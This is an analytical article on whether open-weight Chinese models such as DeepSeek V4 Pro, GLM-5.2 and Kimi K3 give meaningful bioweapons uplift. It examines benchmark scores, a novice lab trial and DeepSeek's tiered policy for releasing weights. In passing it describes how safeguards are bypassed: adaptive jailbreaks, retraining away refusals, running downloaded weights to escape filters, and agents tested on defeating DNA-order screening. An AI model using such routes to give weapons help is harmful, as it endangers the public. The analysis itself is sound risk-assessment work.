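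DeepSeek's models were close behind on the two tests most relevant to weapons. V4 Pro scored 52% on the virology test, and the smaller V4.1 Flash scored 60% on the human pathogen test, where every open model in the comparison beat the expert reference.

The best closed models do not score far above this. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored about 61% on the same version of the virology test with its biology filters off. GLM-5.2, which is five months older, scored less than five points lower. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Reflection used only the 107 questions that need no images, while SecureBio used the whole test but left out any questions the model refused. Even so, the contrast with Anthropic's scores from 2025 is large.

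On Anthropic's 2025 pathogen scores, a filter that blocked nine in ten attempts would remove about 65% of the help, even if every blocked user switched to an open-weight model. The same calculation with scores of 56.4 for GLM-5.2 and 61 for Astra gives about 7%. The two figures come from different tests, and both assume that help is proportional to score. Still, the claim that open-weight models give comparable help is much easier to defend now than when people first made the argument about DeepSeek.

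The evidence is less clear on longer tasks. SecureBio also tests whether a model working by itself with software tools can defeat the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In Reflection's run, Kimi K3 scored highest among open models, averaging 46.2%. A copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored 69.8% on a later version that SecureBio calls "advanced". If that version is also harder, as its name suggests, the real gap is wider than the measured difference of about 24 points. Such a gap would fit CAISI's results, in which DeepSeek kept up best on short questions and fell behind on extended work, and an attacker might well need help with both.

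Kimi K3 was the strongest open model on three of these five tests, so it matters more that neither the British AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart, CAISI, appears to have published a biology assessment of it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cybersecurity, and found K3 well below the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2.

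### Whether the help works in a laboratory

A model that answers questions better than an expert may not enable a novice to do an expert's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to virology, either with AI models or with only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether novices completed the core set of tasks.

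The result is only weakly reassuring. Marshall and colleagues point out that so few people in either group completed the whole workflow that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. There were also signs that the models helped with individual steps. Success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as high with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

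Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American policy institute, are more worried. In *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), they argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the assumption that weapons work needs tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained only by practice. They cite people without formal training who carried out difficult technical projects, and argue that models of the time could already put much of the necessary knowledge into words. They also think assessments neglect how much a model might help someone who already has some skill.

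Brent and McKelvey's paper came out before the trial, but the two conflict on whether good written guidance can make up for a lack of practice. The trial found little sign that it can for novices with limited time in the laboratory. Their argument is stronger for trained people, whom the trial did not include, and for anyone willing to keep failing for months. But a model's ability to describe the steps correctly does not show that the person reading them will succeed.

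Neither study is very informative about the models of late 2026. Brent and McKelvey examined models from 2024, and the trial by Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025. Because open models lag behind closed ones, the trial is probably most informative about the open models of early 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was about level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are stronger than that, and the best closed models are stronger still.

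Reflection's small trial comparing Kimi K3 with Beam is the closest thing to a human test of a current Chinese model. It had no group working without a model, so it could not measure uplift over the internet alone, and nobody tested the resulting plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

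## How Chinese developers and officials have responded

In February 2025, Amodei said that DeepSeek's model had no blocks on bioweapons information. His remark drew plenty of comment in China, much of it about his motives. DeepSeek does not appear to have answered him publicly. It has since published a safety evaluation of R1, paid an outside organisation to test a newer model and, in December 2026, set conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable systems.

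### Reactions to Amodei

Several Chinese social media accounts translated the whole interview, and some included Amodei's criticism of China's government. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected the responses. One WeChat account agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another accused Amodei of double standards for calling DeepSeek unsafe and wanting to restrict China's supply of chips while inviting Chinese researchers to work in America. An investment blog took him to mean that containing China mattered more than AI safety, and objected that this shifted responsibility for AI's risks onto China.

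These suspicions had some basis. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls, and Amodei wanted the controls to preserve an American lead. But his motives don't affect whether R1 answered the questions, and none of the commentators ChinaTalk quoted disputed that it did. Those commentators were a handful of bloggers and media accounts, so their posts are poor evidence of what Chinese AI researchers thought.

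### What DeepSeek disclosed about its own models

When Nature published its R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could jailbreak both R1 and V3, the model underneath it. According to Parameter's *DeepSeek Flags Safety Bypass Risks in Open AI Models*, DeepSeek's models scored slightly above their rivals on safety benchmarks but remained vulnerable without external safeguards. The Nature paper rated R1 without those safeguards as about as safe as GPT-4o, which is limited reassurance because Cisco had easily jailbroken GPT-4o.

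A much fuller assessment followed in November 2026. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, to test the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares that version with the April one, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In biology, as in the other four areas tested, V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and the best closed models. It still beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thought it might reduce the knowledge needed for some tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, including laboratory troubleshooting.

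Concordia AI also measured how much system-level safeguards contributed to V4 Pro's safety. When testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Adding system-level safeguards improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. So someone who downloads the model instead of using DeepSeek's service avoids more protection in biology than in any other area tested.

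DeepSeek paid for this work, but the fee did not depend on the results, and Concordia AI says DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto them. The unflattering findings make that easier to believe. A bigger limitation is that Concordia AI tested the model through an interface, as an ordinary customer would, and did not retrain it to remove its refusals. The scores without filters are therefore a lower bound on what a determined attacker could get from the model, as is CAISI's result for GLM-5.2.

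### How the December 2026 policy works

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. By the next day the document had gone from DeepSeek's website, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), which gave no reason for the removal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), published a day after that, still described the policy as current. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or may only be correcting the document.

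DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For chemical and biological risks, the company asks whether a model makes it easier to design, develop, acquire, release, spread or use a weapon. It commits to remaining an open-weight developer, and requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights.

Evaluators first ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in its release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question with deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. The distinction between ability and tendency is less helpful for biological weapons, because the worry is what a person does with the model, and a person who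 holds the weights can retrain a model that tends to refuse.

Before releasing any weights, DeepSeek must test the model again with its system-level safeguards switched off. The company has good reason to know that these safeguards don't carry over to downloaded copies. Its hosted chatbot refuses many questions about Chinese politics, but people who ran V3 on their own computers in early 2025 found that it would discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, and others soon posted modified copies of DeepSeek's models that they advertised as uncensored. People could avoid a biology filter on DeepSeek's servers just as easily by running the model themselves.

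However, the test as described turns off only the filters and leaves the model's trained refusals in place. OpenAI trained the refusals out of gpt-oss before measuring its capabilities. If a DeepSeek model refuses some of the test questions, the company could underestimate how much help the model would give once someone retrains it.

The model then falls into one of three tiers based on the results. DeepSeek compares it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models separately in each of the four areas.

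| Tier | The model's level in that risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), testing without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the ethics committee |
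| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek says it will not cross, whatever other models can do. Guancha reports that the company based its red lines on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published. Five red lines cover the four areas, and each is defined by where people use the model, who poses the threat, and what the model enables them to do.

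According to Cheng Qian's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), an article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi, DeepSeek estimates how severe and how likely each kind of harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not go ahead with that release. It can pause, substitute a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

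In 2025 Zhidongxi called Amodei's views "rather extreme". Cheng's article describes model safety as an urgent problem and presents DeepSeek's policy alongside decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down.

### A model that is average except in biology

Zhao Pengchao's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) explains that a model's tier for each risk does not depend on its overall ranking. If DeepSeek trained a model that ranked in the middle of the field overall but matched the best closed models in biology, the model would be L1 for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and L3 for chemical and biological risk.

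DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website if tests showed that filters kept the risk acceptable. To release the weights, it would have to show that the risk without those filters stays below the red line by a documented margin, and the ethics committee would have to agree. Otherwise, DeepSeek would have to keep the model on its own servers or try to remove its biology skills and test it again. A policy based on average ability would have let this model through. CAISI's results suggest that such a model is plausible, since V4 Pro was closer to the American frontier in science than it was overall.

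In practice the tiers may be hard to tell apart. On the virology test described earlier, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%. By those two figures alone, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, at 52%, would be L1, a model at 58% would be L2, and one at 61% would be L3. Less than five points separate the easiest tier from the strictest. The open models answered 107 questions, so a score in this range has a standard error of nearly five points, and chance could move a model from one tier to another. DeepSeek can reduce the problem by using many tests, but it must then decide what to do when they disagree.

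Tiers based on scores can also miss risks that don't depend on being the strongest model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 60% on the test about dangerous pathogens, just under GLM-5.2's 60.7%. On that test alone, it would be L1. But Flash is smaller than V4 Pro, and smaller models need less computing power, so a release like this could give more people access to nearly the best help available.

### The rising baseline

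Like OpenAI and Reflection before they released their own models, DeepSeek compares models on the reasoning that a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. By definition, an L1 release does not raise the highest level of ability available.

But an L2 release can raise it, and the next model is then compared with the new level. The invented scores below show what happens if the best open and closed models each improve by five points a round. The last column gives the tier of a model that scores 60 in biology.

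| Round | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier of a model scoring 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | L3 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 | L2 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | L2 |
| 4 | 65 | 75 | L1 |

The model is as capable in round 4 as in round 1, but it has moved from the strictest tier to the most relaxed one. The open-weight column rises by five points each round, fifteen in total. If a weapons project needs help worth 58, open models pass that level between rounds 2 and 3, even though that step is no larger than the others.

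When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger closed model behind biology filters, the boundary between L2 and L3 rises, even though attackers may be unable to use the new ability. DeepSeek could then release a model as L2 that would have been L3 a few months earlier. Other open-weight developers move the lower boundary. If Moonshot publishes a model with dangerous biology skills, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model becomes L1, regardless of what DeepSeek would have decided on its own.

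The red lines are supposed to prevent this, because they don't depend on what rivals have released. In the table, the model that raises the open-weight score to 60 would be L2 when its developer proposed to release it, so red-line analysis could block it. But the policy requires that analysis only starting at L2. Once any developer has published a model beyond the line, any weaker DeepSeek model falls into L1 and doesn't need the analysis, even if it is also beyond the line. By then the extra harm from one more model may be small, though not necessarily zero, since a new model might be cheaper to run or better at some step where the older one fails.

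DeepSeek requires its risk estimates to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, so it has at least noticed that small increases can add up. Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern about gpt-oss. However, no particular total obliges DeepSeek to stop, which makes recording it less useful.

### How much the policy binds DeepSeek

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. Fixed limits would be hard to write because a score that indicates danger on one biology test may mean little on another. Anthropic also relies on judgement to set its thresholds. But the phrase "sufficient safety margin" gives a lot of discretion to a company that also wants to publish the model.

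Only DeepSeek's own employees vote on whether to release its models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases. That helps, but Liu doubts whether companies will strictly enforce such safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

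DeepSeek must use each new model's public documentation to confirm that it carried out the assessment, name the areas covered, summarise the results, including any external tests, and explain why it released the model. It has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. There are good reasons to keep some biological details private, but the company could share the full analysis privately with a body such as Concordia AI.

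Some of the listed safeguards would do little against an attacker. DeepSeek counts licence terms among them, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict their use, and someone building a weapon would be unlikely to obey a licence. The preference for safeguards that still work after release is more promising. DeepSeek already says it filters its training data, and the Deep Ignorance experiment suggests that the effects of filtering out dangerous biology can survive some retraining, at least in small models. If DeepSeek filtered thoroughly and tested the result, it would address the weakness that most concerns critics of open-weight models.

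The policy will probably have little immediate effect on biological risk, even if DeepSeek follows it fully. Concordia AI found V4 Pro below the best open-weight models in every area, so the policy would apparently have put it in L1 and allowed its release. The strongest open models on the biology tests described earlier came from Zhipu and Moonshot, and DeepSeek's policy does not apply to them.

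### Other Chinese developers

Alibaba and Tencent have also announced precautions. Guancha reports that both recently said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of releasing weights. Removing an ability before release suits open-weight models because it does not depend on a filter. But these announcements were about hacking, and developers may weaken a model's hacking skills without changing its biology skills.

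The research firm SemiAnalysis found in October 2026 that Chinese developers still publish few safety tests. Concordia AI fills part of this gap with what it calls China's first third-party platform for monitoring frontier AI risks, which uses benchmarks and simulated attacks to track misuse and loss of control across developers. In its report on V4 Pro, Concordia AI found that with system-level safeguards on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, so its remaining weakness without those safeguards is probably not unique to DeepSeek.

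Moonshot has faced the most direct accusation about biology since Amodei's. In September 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that Moonshot's Kimi models had given advice on bioweapons. The report is consistent with the low refusal rates that Marshall and colleagues measured for Kimi K2.6. Those rates don't show whether the advice was any good, but Kimi K3's scores make such a report harder to dismiss than one about R1 was in early 2025.

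### The Chinese government's position

Beijing could impose rules on all these companies at once, but so far it has mostly encouraged them to publish their models. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief from Stanford University, conclude that government support contributed substantially to the success of China's open-weight models, though they see "no guarantee it will continue". In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in favour of open source but also of security and control. Officials could cite his remarks to defend either unrestricted release or new limits.

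Radio Svoboda's *Китай хоче обмежити доступ до своїх ШІ-моделей із-за кордону*, from the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that China wants to restrict access to its AI models from abroad. But open release has won Chinese companies users around the world, and Meinhardt and Nong think widespread adoption could change which countries' technology other nations rely on. A government that values that influence would lose a lot by closing its models.

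If Beijing restricted foreign access, its reasons might be unrelated to biological weapons. The restriction could still affect later models much as a safety rule would, provided nobody leaked the weights and no developer elsewhere released an equally capable model. But a rule that only kept models from foreigners would not address misuse inside China.

Amodei objected in 2025 that no law could bind both American and Chinese developers. Each government can still regulate its own developers, and the two could agree to adopt similar rules. No US–China agreement on releasing model weights appears to have been made public.
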